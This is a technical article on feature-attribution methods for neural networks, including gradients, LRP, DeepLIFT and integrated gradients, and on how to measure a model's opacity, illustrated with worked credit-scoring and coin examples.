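# Feature attribution in neural networks and measures of a model's overall opacity

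## What attribution and opacity mean

Feature attribution is a way of explaining a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each input a number for its share of the credit. Opacity concerns the model as a whole, as a particular person encounters it, and researchers have proposed several ways to measure it with a single number.

Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate the risk that applicants will default. One applicant has missed two payments in the past year and is using 90 percent of a credit card's limit. The model's estimate is above the bank's cutoff, so the bank declines the loan. The applicant wants to know which inputs led to the rejection. Under American law, a creditor must state specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to obtain them, as Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) explain in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*. The bank's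 risk staff, who have watched the model score thousands of cases, want to know how much of its behaviour they still don't know. An attribution answers the applicant's question, and the question here is whether any collection of attributions can also answer the staff's.

### Credit for one output

A model here is a function that takes a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and returns a number F(x), in this case an estimate of risk. A trained neural network and a one-line formula are both models in this sense. A feature is one unit of the input that can receive credit, such as a pixel of an image, a token (a word or a piece of one) in a text, or a column in a table of loan applications. Whoever computes the attribution chooses the units. Sudjianto and Burakov treat a card's balance, limit and utilisation as one feature because utilisation is balance divided by limit, so changing one of the three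 alone would produce a record that no applicant could have.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a list of n numbers in which the i-th is the contribution of xᵢ to F(x), relative to a reference input x′ called the baseline. The paper requires a baseline because anyone who blames an outcome on a cause is, at least implicitly, comparing that outcome with what would have happened without the cause. For a network that recognises objects in pictures, it uses an all-black image to represent absence.

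A loan application has no equivalent of the black image used as a baseline for image models, because an income of zero counts heavily against an applicant instead of representing missing information. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the bank Wells Fargo, therefore uses an applicant whom the bank would accept as the baseline, and divides up the difference between that applicant's score and the declined applicant's. The paper discusses using near-maximum values of the predictors, their medians, the acceptable point closest to the declined applicant, or the closest acceptable point that the applicant could reach by changing only some attributes.

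The choice matters even in the simplest model. Let the score be the log-odds of default, meaning the natural logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment, and let

F = −3 + 0.8 × (missed payments) + 2 × (share of card limit in use).

The applicant scores −3 + 1.6 + 1.8 = 0.4, and the bank declines anyone above −1.5. In a linear model each feature's credit is its coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the baseline's value. Here are the credits against two applicants whom the bank would accept:

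| Baseline applicant | Baseline score | Credit to missed payments | Credit to card use | Gap in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payments, 30% of limit in use | −2.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| One missed payment, 10% of limit in use | −2.0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

The credits in each row sum to the gap, a property called completeness. But although the model and the applicant are the same in both rows, the main reason for the rejection is missed payments in one and card use in the other.

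Sudjianto and Burakov measured how often the choice of baseline changes the leading reason for declining an applicant, using a simulated population of borrowers and a model built from many small decision trees. They compared each declined applicant with 50 random applicants who had narrowly passed, and then with the 50 narrowly passing applicants whose records the model treated as most similar. The leading reason changed for 32 percent of those declined. In one case, which they picked because the change was so large, the applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53 percent of the card limit. Against the random group, the payment record was attributed 1.87 log-odds units and card use −0.07. Against the similar group, the figures were 0.61 and 1.14. The payment record counted for less in the second comparison because the similar applicants all had delinquencies too. Both results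 are valid, but an attribution is incomplete unless its baseline is stated.

In a linear model, the choice of baseline determines each feature's attribution. Most models are not linear, though. If the effect of high card use depends on how many payments the applicant has missed, part of the gap comes from the two features jointly, and an attribution method needs a rule for splitting that part between them.

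### Uncertainty in bits

Saying how much somebody does not know requires a unit, and many measures of opacity borrow theirs from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948. The entropy of a variable Y is the average uncertainty about Y before anyone observes it:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits, since a guess of heads is usually right. The decisions of a bank that rejects one applicant in ten have the same entropy for an observer who knows only the rejection rate.

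Conditional entropy, H(Y|X), is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after the observer learns X. For example, if two fair coins are tossed and Y is "yes" only when both land heads, Y is "yes" a quarter of the time and H(Y) = 0.81 bits. Let X be the result of the first coin. Half the time it is tails, so Y must be "no" and 0 bits remain. The other half it is heads, so Y depends on the second coin and 1 bit remains. H(Y|X) is the average of these, 0.5 bits.

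Mutual information is the entropy of Y minus the entropy that remains once X is known, I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X). The first coin carries 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits about Y, and by symmetry so does the second. Together the coins determine Y, so they carry all 0.81 bits. This is 0.19 bits more than the sum of their separate amounts, so even with two inputs the information does not divide neatly between them.

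These quantities are averages over many possible inputs, whereas an attribution concerns a single input. They also depend on whose probabilities go into the formula. The p in H(Y) can be a frequency in a population or one person's degree of belief, and the second reading connects bits to opacity.

### Opaque to whom

The standard philosophical account of opacity comes from work on computer simulation. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines a process as epistemically opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not know every epistemically relevant element of the process at that time. The process is essentially opaque if the agent's nature makes such knowledge impossible. Humphreys regarded most simulations as essentially opaque to humans because no person or group could in practice retrace the computation.

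Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, applies this account to machine learning and stresses that opacity is a lack of knowledge and is relative to an agent. He counts an element as relevant if the agent can cite it to explain another element or the system's output, so which elements are relevant depends on the agent's job. In his loan example, the same model can be transparent to a teller and opaque to a regulator. The teller types in income, date of birth and home address, and needs to know the format of each field. The employee who makes the decision needs to know that an output of 0.794 means high risk. The regulator needs to find out whether the system has learned to associate a foreign place of birth with high risk, and an engineer needs to know the internal variables that lead from input to output.

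Many computer scientists treat opacity as inherent in certain models, so that neural networks are opaque and small decision trees are not. Facchini and Termine object in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems* that which model is more opaque depends on the user's purpose. They point out that researchers who study human vision regard deep networks as more transparent than rule-based models, because the networks show how an architecture somewhat like the brain could perform visual tasks. A biologist looking for the mechanism of a disease may find a network and a decision tree equally opaque, since neither reveals it.

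European law has reached a similar position. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes a judgment about an Austrian mobile operator that refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer must be able to understand which personal data were used in the decision and how. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, since a model is still opaque to a person who has full access to it but cannot read it.

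The remedy also depends on who lacks the knowledge. In *Deep opacity in AI*, Müller (2025) distinguishes three kinds of opacity. Opacity is shallow when a bank could explain a rejection to its customer but does not, standard when the bank's own analysts do not know the explanation, and deep when they could not possibly find out. The bank could end shallow opacity by giving the customer a list of reasons, but the risk staff in the opening example have no one better informed to ask.

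Humphreys's definition of opacity is yes-or-no, so an observer who misses one relevant element is in the same position as one who misses all of them. He remarks that readers could construct their own definitions of partial opacity. Anyone who wants to express opacity as a number has to construct such a definition and decide which elements or behaviours count, and for which observer. Even a figure for "the model alone" depends on such choices, because its designer has decided what counts as readable.

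A network is inference-opaque when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives the outputs it does for its inputs. It is training-opaque when they cannot say how its training data produced its parameters. Either kind of opacity can occur without the other. A decision tree with a million branches is too large for anyone to understand as a whole, yet an analyst may be able to recompute any one branch from the data. A network with only two parameters is easy to follow, but their values may depend on the order in which the training examples happened to arrive.

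Feature attribution can address only inference-opacity. It works from the model F, the input x and the baseline x′, and uses training data, if at all, only to supply baselines. If two banks trained identical models on different customers' records, a declined applicant would get the same attribution from both, given the same baseline. Other techniques trace an output back to training examples.

The words "in general" set a demanding standard even for inference-opacity, because an attribution explains only one output. Zednik finds uses for heatmaps, which are attributions drawn over an input. An employee who sees an implausibly high risk score can first check the inputs that received the most credit, and might find a wrongly formatted date of birth there sooner than a misspelt surname. But to learn why the system behaves as it does, the user has to recognise something meaningful in the highlighted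 inputs, and machine learning often picks up patterns that people have no name for. Explaining how the internal steps work requires other methods.

### Credit, information and ignorance

Discussions of explainability often confuse three things: the credit an input receives for one output, the information inputs carry about outputs, and an observer's ignorance of the model. Small examples show how they differ.

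Suppose a model takes two fair coin tosses as input, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and returns 1 when the coins differ and 0 when they match. Going from the baseline (0, 0) to the input (1, 0) changes only the first coin and raises the output from 0 to 1, so the first coin gets the whole credit of 1. Yet knowing only the first coin gives zero bits of information about the output, which is still equally likely to be 0 or 1.

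Conversely, a feature can carry information about the score and receive no credit. Suppose the bank's table lists missed payments twice, in two identical columns, and the model uses only one of them. Changing the unused column never changes the score, so by the axioms of Sundararajan and colleagues it should receive no credit, even though it carries exactly as many bits about the score as the column the model uses.

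A feature's credit for a score can differ just as sharply from the information it gives about the event the score is meant to predict. In Sudjianto and Burakov's extreme case, card use received slightly negative credit against the random group, whose members on average used the same share of their limits as the applicant. But once everything else in the file was known, learning the applicant's card record raised the true log-odds of default by 1.05, which nearly triples the odds. Sudjianto and Burakov could compute the true figure because they had written the simulation. They also warn lenders not to present such evidence about default as the reason for a rejection, since the reason has to explain the score.

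Ignorance of the model is a separate source of uncertainty about the output. Suppose an observer knows that the coin model returns 1 either when the coins differ or when they match, and considers the two rules equally likely. After seeing both coins, this observer still has 1 bit of uncertainty about the output, while the model's author has none. In this example, observing a single output removes the uncertainty. With a large network, an engineer may know every parameter, and so have no uncertainty left about F(x) in Shannon's sense, but still be unable to say what the network will do without running it. Some measures of opacity therefore count only usable information, the part that an observer with limited computing ability can extract.

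## Gradient saliency and relevance propagation

Many attribution methods for neural networks start from the gradient, the list of partial derivatives ∂F/∂xᵢ of the output F with respect to each feature xᵢ. A partial derivative is the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. Computing the gradient takes little computation because backpropagation finds the derivatives for all features in one backward pass, however many features there are. It starts at the output and multiplies together the derivatives of successive layers.

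### Sensitivity and contribution

The bank's model, F = −3 + 0.8 × (missed payments) + 2 × (share of card limit in use), has the gradient (0.8, 2) for every applicant. Ranking the inputs by gradient puts card use first, although missed payments received more credit (1.6 against 1.2) in the comparison with an applicant who had missed none. The gradient also depends on units. If the bank recorded card use as a percentage from 0 to 100, its derivative would drop from 2 to 0.02, while its credit would stay at 1.2.

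In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) use a model of two investments to distinguish the output's sensitivity to an input from that input's contribution. The model predicts capital after ten years as 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second. The gradient, (1.05, 10), correctly shows that the next dollar should go into the second. But if somebody invests $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first contributes $105,000 and the second only $10,000. The gradient is the right tool for questions about small changes, and researchers have proved that it answers some of them. An applicant who asks why they were rejected, however, is usually asking about contribution.

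Explaining single classifications this way goes back to *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009). The paper used the gradient of a class's probability to explain, among other things, a model that predicts whether a chemical causes mutations. Epoxides, groups of atoms that tend to make molecules mutagenic, had positive gradients in almost all compounds except steroids, where the gradients were just below zero. Toxicologists already knew that steroids are immune to this effect, so the gradients had revealed a real exception that the model had learned.

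Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to image networks. They reasoned that the size of a pixel's weight in a linear model shows its importance, and that any smooth network is approximately linear near a given image, with the gradient as its weights. Their saliency map gives each pixel the largest absolute gradient among its three colour channels, so it doesn't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. The maps still located objects in a public competition with an error of 46.4 percent. The winner's error was 29.9 percent, but its designers had trained it on the objects' locations, while Simonyan and colleagues had used only whole-image labels.

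The approximation fails when the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a network of one feature,

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x),

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, a standard building block of neural networks. The output climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 from there on. At x = 2 the term ReLU(−1) is 0, so the output is 1 and the gradient is 0. Yet raising x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1, and no other feature could have done it. This problem, called saturation, is awkward because a network's output is often flattest where the evidence is strongest. Baehrens and colleagues had acknowledged it in their own method. Where the probability peaks they suggested second derivatives, which show which feature matters but not in which direction. Where it is completely flat, second derivatives fail too. For that case they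 proposed taking the gradient of a smoother imitation of the classifier, which gives useful answers only at points not too far from the border between classes.

Removing features one at a time does not solve this problem either. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a version of the example in which the output rises with the sum of two inputs and then levels off. When both inputs are 1, the gradient is zero for each, and setting either one to 0 leaves the output unchanged because the other is enough to keep it at its maximum.

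### Multiplying, averaging and pooling gradients

One common modification multiplies each derivative by the value of its feature, xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ, which turns a rate into an amount. For the declined applicant, who has two missed payments and 90 percent of the limit in use, the amounts are 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 and 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. They sum to 3.4, the difference between the applicant's score of 0.4 and the score of −3 for a person with zeros for both features. Gradient times input therefore implicitly uses a baseline of zero, as Shrikumar and colleagues point out.

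Because of that hidden baseline, black pixels always get zero credit if an image file encodes black as 0, so the map for a correctly recognised black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) raise this objection in *SmoothGrad* and add that the sharper look of these maps may come from edges in the photograph itself. Multiplying by the input also doesn't fix saturation, since the gradient at x = 2 is 0 and the product is 2 × 0 = 0.

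Smilkov and colleagues were mainly concerned with noise. Raw gradient maps are speckled with bright pixels that seem to have nothing to do with the object. To find out why, they altered an image along a path so short that its two ends looked identical to a person. The network classified every image on the path correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel swung widely. They concluded that a local average would be more meaningful than the gradient at one point, and proposed

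SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × Σₖ M(x + εₖ),

where M is the gradient map and each εₖ is a fresh draw of random noise with standard deviation σ. They recommend setting σ at 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond n = 50. Baehrens and colleagues had suggested something similar eight years earlier, averaging gradients over a box around the input to dampen the effect of outliers.

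The original paper's evidence for SmoothGrad is that its maps looked more coherent than raw gradients on 200 random images. Visual coherence is weak evidence because a network may really depend on scattered pixels, as the paper acknowledges. Random noise can also push pixels outside the range of valid values. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces part of the remaining speckle to this problem and finds it in almost every SmoothGrad map, in a proportion of up to 12.6 percent. SmoothGrad also doesn't eliminate saturation. In the one-feature example at x = 2, with σ = 0.4, only about 0.6 percent of the noisy copies fall below 1, where the slope is 1, so the average gradient is 0.006.

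Grad-CAM gives up detail to get a steadier picture. Convolutional networks, the standard design for images when the method appeared, produce feature maps, which are grids of numbers showing where in the picture a learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, first work out how strongly the score y of a class depends on each feature map Aᵏ, by averaging the gradient over the map's Z cells:

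αₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.

They then add up the feature maps with these weights and keep only the positive part, L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ). In the networks they tested, the last convolutional layer gives a 14 by 14 grid, which the user enlarges to cover the image. On one such network, Grad-CAM's top prediction of an object's location was wrong 56.5 percent of the time, compared with 61.1 percent for Simonyan and colleagues' saliency map. However, Grad-CAM assigns credit to cells of a hidden layer, and its final step removes the negative values, which count against the class. The remaining values need not sum to the class score.

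### Passing credit back through the layers

Another family of methods keeps the backward pass but changes what travels along it. Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, comes from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. The output neuron starts with a relevance equal to the output itself. Each neuron k then divides its relevance Rₖ among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each one supplied:

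share of neuron i = Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ,

where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and wᵢₖ is the weight on its connection to k. If k has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs supplied 4 and −1, they receive 8 and −2. The total is still 6. Every neuron adds up the shares it receives and passes them on, until the relevance reaches the input features.

Bach and colleagues define LRP by this conservation of the total. Many rules satisfy it, but conservation alone does not guarantee a meaningful attribution. Their example is a rule for a linear classifier that conserves relevance but assigns every feature the same sign as the output, so no feature could count against a prediction. The proportional rule avoids this, but its denominator can come close to zero, so the common version, ε-LRP, adds a small constant ε to keep the division stable.

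DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, propagates differences from a baseline. The user runs the network on the input and on the baseline, and records how much each neuron's activation differs. A linear layer passes credit back according to its weights. At a nonlinear unit such as a ReLU, the Rescale rule replaces the derivative with the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input.

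In the saturation example, moving x from 0 to 2 takes 1 − x from 1 to −1, a change of −2, and ReLU(1 − x) from 1 to 0, a change of −1. The ratio of the second change to the first is ½. The two minus signs in the formula cancel, so x gets 2 × ½ = 1, the whole increase in the output. LRP, by contrast, assigns all the relevance at x = 2 to the constant and none to x, because the constant contributes 1 and the ReLU contributes 0.

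| Method | Value for x at x = 0.5 | Value for x at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0.5 | 0 |
| ε-LRP | 0.5 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT, baseline 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Actual rise in output from x = 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The second and third rows match because ε-LRP equals gradient times input, apart from the small effect of ε, in any network whose only nonlinear units are ReLUs. Ancona and colleagues proved this. It holds because a ReLU's output divided by its input is the same as its derivative, 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) derives the same result in a different way. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, state it for ReLU networks without biases, the constants that a layer adds to its inputs. The equality still holds with biases as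 long as they keep their own share of relevance, but this leaves less relevance for the features, as the constant 1 did above. Without biases, DeepLIFT with a baseline of zero also gives the same attributions, so agreement among the three methods on such a network is no extra evidence that the attributions are right.

These methods give different results with other units. A sigmoid unit outputs 0.5 when its input is 0, so its ratio of output to input grows without limit near zero, and Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP then concentrated the credit on a few features. In networks that multiply signals together, DeepLIFT's credits may not sum to the change in output.

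Sundararajan and colleagues make a more basic objection, that two networks computing the same function should get the same attributions. These two do compute the same function:

A = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

B = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

Networks A and B both return 1 at x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, and both return 0 at the zero baseline. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule credits the features with 1.5 and −0.5 in A, but with 2 and −1 in B. The ordinary gradient is (1, −1) in both, because the chain rule holds exactly for derivatives but only approximately for the ratios of finite changes that DeepLIFT uses. DeepLIFT therefore handles saturation, but the credit it assigns depends partly on how the function is written. Sundararajan and colleagues raise the same objection to LRP, though on ReLU networks ε-LRP avoids the problem because it equals gradient times input.

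### Adding the same function to every logit

The gradient has a weakness of its own, which depends on which output a researcher differentiates. A classifier usually computes one raw score fᵢ for each class, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ). Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, consider what happens when someone adds the same function of the input, g(x), to every logit:

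exp(fᵢ + g) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ + g) = exp(g) exp(fᵢ) / [exp(g) Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)] = pᵢ

∇(fᵢ + g) = ∇fᵢ + ∇g

The first line shows that every probability stays the same for every input. The second shows that the gradient of each logit changes by ∇g, where g can be any function with a gradient.

The bank's model can be written as a classifier with two logits, F for "default" and 0 for "repay". Adding g = −2 × (share of card limit in use) to both leaves the probability of default unchanged. The default logit becomes −3 + 0.8 × (missed payments), so its gradient with respect to card use is zero. The repay logit becomes −2 × (share of card limit in use). Anyone who looked only at a saliency map of the default logit would conclude that the bank ignores card use.

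Image networks can be manipulated in the same way. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes an altered version of VGG19, a well-known image classifier. Heatmaps computed from its logits highlighted the upper left corner whatever class the network assigned, while heatmaps computed from its probabilities did not change. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes that even without deliberate tampering, two training runs could produce models with identical outputs near a given input but very different logit gradients.

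A map of one logit therefore mixes effects that favour this class over the others with effects that move all the scores together. Only the first kind changes the probabilities. Simonyan and colleagues' saliency maps and Grad-CAM both use logits, so the result applies to them. It does not apply to the method of Baehrens and colleagues, who differentiated a probability. However, the gradient of a probability saturates, shrinking towards zero as the network becomes certain. When there are two classes to compare, the difference between their logits, such as a bank's log-odds score, avoids both problems because g cancels and no softmax flattens the result.

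Logit gradients often outline the object in the picture, which is odd if they can be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that an ordinary classifier's logits also act as a rough model of what images of each class look like. The gradient of the "dog" logit would then point towards a more typical picture of a dog, rather than towards what separates dogs from cats. They tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, by adding a training term that brings this implicit model closer to the real distribution of images. The gradients became more structured and explanatory, even though accuracy fell from 78.0 to 72.2 percent. Pushing the implicit model away from the data made the gradients less structured and explanatory. The idea that ordinary training produces the same alignment by accident is still a conjecture. If it is right, a map that neatly outlines the dog is poor evidence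 of how the network tells dogs from cats. Randomisation tests, which scramble a network's weights, can check this suspicion directly.

### Gradients in language models

A language model reads a sequence of tokens and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Each input token enters as a long list of numbers, its embedding, so a gradient gives a whole list per token, and the researcher has to reduce it to one figure. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, do this with a general recipe. Let y be the model's final hidden state, the list of numbers from which it computes all the logits, and let Jₜ be the matrix of derivatives of y with respect to the embedding of token t. The user picks a direction v in the space of hidden states, and the influence of the token is the length of a vector:

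influence of token t = ‖vᵀJₜ‖.

A token's influence is the furthest that a small change of fixed size to its embedding could move y along v. One backward pass gives the influence of every token in the context. In one example on a single workstation graphics card, this pass took 0.027 seconds, compared with 0.069 seconds for the model's prediction.

Liu and colleagues propose three directions. Semantic Scope uses the weights that produce the logit of one chosen token, so it is a saliency map in the style of Simonyan and colleagues. On the small model LLaMA-3.2 1B, it traced the prediction that a person was "liberal" to the word "Columbia", and the prediction of "conservative" to "the South". Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change in y most alters the whole probability distribution. This suits translation, where several next words may be equally good. Temperature Scope uses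 the direction of y itself, which controls how sharply the distribution peaks.

To test the scores, they replaced the 5, 10 and 20 percent of tokens with the highest scores with zeros and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. They ran this on six models of 1 to 4 billion parameters and two datasets: LAMBADA, where the last word of a passage depends on distant clues, and IWSLT2017, which contains German–English translations. The table gives three of the twelve combinations. A more negative number means a larger fall, so the method found tokens that mattered more.

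| Method | LLaMA-3.2 1B, LAMBADA | Qwen2.5 1.5B, LAMBADA | Gemma-3 4B, IWSLT2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | −0.26 | −0.35 | −0.18 |
| Gradient times input | −1.28 | −1.72 | −1.17 |
| Integrated gradients | −1.19 | −1.71 | −1.34 |
| Semantic Scope | −1.30 | −1.68 | −1.06 |
| Temperature Scope | −1.32 | −1.86 | −0.99 |
| Fisher Scope | −1.32 | −1.77 | −1.20 |

The best Scope significantly outperformed the best older method in 10 of the 12 combinations. One comparison was inconclusive, and in the other, Gemma-3 4B with translations, the clear winner was integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a baseline. Many of the margins are small compared with the gap between any gradient method and random deletion. Because the gradient measures only sensitivity to small changes and deleting a token is a large change, that gap is evidence that local sensitivity helps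 to find the tokens these models depend on.

The strong results of Fisher and Temperature Scope are more surprising, since neither considers which token is correct. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that the tokens that move the whole distribution are also the ones its likely predictions depend on. The logit-shift result may also be part of the reason. Adding the same vector to the weights of every logit changes Semantic Scope's scores, even though it changes no probability. Fisher Scope's direction stays the same because its formula depends only on differences between logits. Temperature Scope does not use those weights.

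None of the three satisfies completeness. Each score is a length, which is never negative, so a token that made the prediction less likely scores just like one that made it more likely, and the scores do not sum to any output. Scores can also be high for reasons unrelated to a token's content. When LLaMA-3.2 continued a random walk of numbers, Temperature Scope gave the earliest tokens raised scores. Liu and colleagues attribute this to attention sinks, the tendency of such models to direct attention to the first tokens whatever they contain.

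## Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients deals with saturation by averaging the gradient over many inputs instead of taking it at one. The inputs lie on the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. If the baseline is a black image, they are copies of the picture at every brightness from black to normal. The method comes from Sundararajan and colleagues, and its formula is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

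Here α measures progress along the line, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average derivative for feature i along the line, and the factor in front is the feature's change from baseline to input. In the saturated network of the previous section, the slope is 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and 0 as it goes from 1 to 2. The average slope is ½, so the credit is 2 × ½ = 1, the whole rise in the output. In a linear model the slope is constant, so the formula reduces to the coefficient times the feature's change, the rule that produced the loan applicant's credits.

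### Why the credits add up

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the model's output at each point of the line. By the chain rule,

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)).

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). Integrating the right side term by term gives the sum of the credits, which therefore equals F(x) − F(x′).

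The argument requires the derivatives to exist almost everywhere on the line, and for some networks they don't. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the example of max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The two features are equal all along this line, and the function has no partial derivatives where they are equal, so the attribution does not exist. For inputs just off the line, the attribution exists but is unstable. Changing the input from (1, 0.99) to (0.99, 1) moves the entire attribution from the first feature to the second.

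### Dividing a product

Completeness fixes the total and leaves the division open. Take f = x₁·x₂ at the input (2, 3), with baseline (0, 0). The output rises from 0 to 6. On the straight line the point at α is (2α, 3α), and the derivative for each feature is the value of the other:

- For x₁ the derivative is 3α, which averages 1.5, so the credit is 2 × 1.5 = 3.
- For x₂ the derivative is 2α, which averages 1, so the credit is 3 × 1 = 3.

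Another path first moves x₁ from 0 to 2 and then moves x₂ from 0 to 3. While x₁ moves, x₂ is still 0, so the output stays at 0 and x₁ gets no credit. While x₂ moves, the derivative with respect to x₂ is 2, so x₂ gets a credit of 3 × 2 = 6. The credits are (0, 6), whereas moving x₂ first would give (6, 0). All three divisions sum to 6. Gradient times input gives (6, 6), which counts the joint effect twice.

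A computer approximates the integral by adding up gradients at m evenly spaced points:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1 to m.

For the product, each credit is 3 × (1 + 1/m) with m steps. With one step that is 6, the same as gradient times input, because the sum includes only the input itself. With 20 steps it is 3.15, and with 300 it is 3.01. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5 percent, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network. They advise users to compare the sum of the credits with F(x) − F(x′) and to add steps if the two differ. This check detects only numerical error, since the division (0, 6) would pass it as well as (3, 3).

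### What the axioms settle

Sundararajan and colleagues justified the straight line with axioms, properties that they thought any attribution method ought to have. Besides completeness, they are:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature gets some credit. A second part of the axiom requires zero credit for a feature on which the function never depends.
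- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions.
- Linearity: the attribution for a weighted sum of two models is the same weighted sum of their attributions.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal credit.

Integrated gradients satisfies all of them wherever it is defined. It satisfies implementation invariance because its formula uses only the function's derivatives. It gives credits of 1.5 and −0.5 in both networks A and B from the previous section, where DeepLIFT's credits differed.

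The path that moves x₁ first satisfies everything on the list except symmetry. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore argued for uniqueness in two steps. They first claimed that only path methods, which integrate the gradient along some path, satisfy implementation invariance, linearity, completeness and the second part of sensitivity. They relied on a theorem by Eric Friedman about cost sharing, the economic problem of dividing a project's cost among its participants. They then argued that the straight line is the only path that respects symmetry. On any other path, one feature is ahead of another for some stretch. If the function is a product of the two features on that stretch, the feature that is behind gets more credit, as in the division (0, 6), even though swapping the two would not change the product.

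Both steps have gaps. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn found the first in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022). In Friedman's setting, larger demands never reduce the cost and nobody pays a negative share. A network's output can fall as well as rise, so negative credits must be allowed, which also allows paths that double back. For the product, a path from (0, 0) to (2, 0), (2, 3), (0, 3), back to (0, 0), and then through (2, 0) to (2, 3) again gives −6 to x₁ and 12 to x₂. These credits sum to 6, and the method satisfies all four axioms in the first claim, but a negative credit for x₁ is absurd because raising x₁ never lowers the output.

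Lundstrom and colleagues exclude such paths with another axiom, non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no feature get negative credit if the output never falls along any monotone path from baseline to input, meaning a path on which no feature reverses direction. Under the corrected theorem, a method that satisfies this axiom, completeness, linearity and the second part of sensitivity must be a weighted average over monotone paths. The theorem holds for analytic functions, which equal their Taylor series near each point. It extends to ReLU networks if the method is defined for them and almost none of its paths spend any length of time at points where the network is not differentiable.

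The second gap is that symmetry applies only when two features have equal values, so it doesn't constrain the credits at (2, 3). Lerma and Lucas showed in 2021 that other single paths satisfy all the original axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close the gap with affine scale invariance, which requires that credits stay the same when a feature's units or zero point change. Measuring x₁ in units of 2 and x₂ in units of 3 turns the product into 6uv and the input into (1, 1). Symmetry now applies, so each feature gets a credit of 3. With both axioms, integrated gradients is the only method that uses a single path that never turns back.

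The restriction to a single path matters because the Shapley value, which averages each feature's credit over every order in which the features can switch from baseline to input value, also satisfies these axioms. For the product, it also gives (3, 3). For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives (1, 0), because x₁ is smaller all along the line, while the Shapley value gives (½, ½). Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these answers is somewhat subjective.

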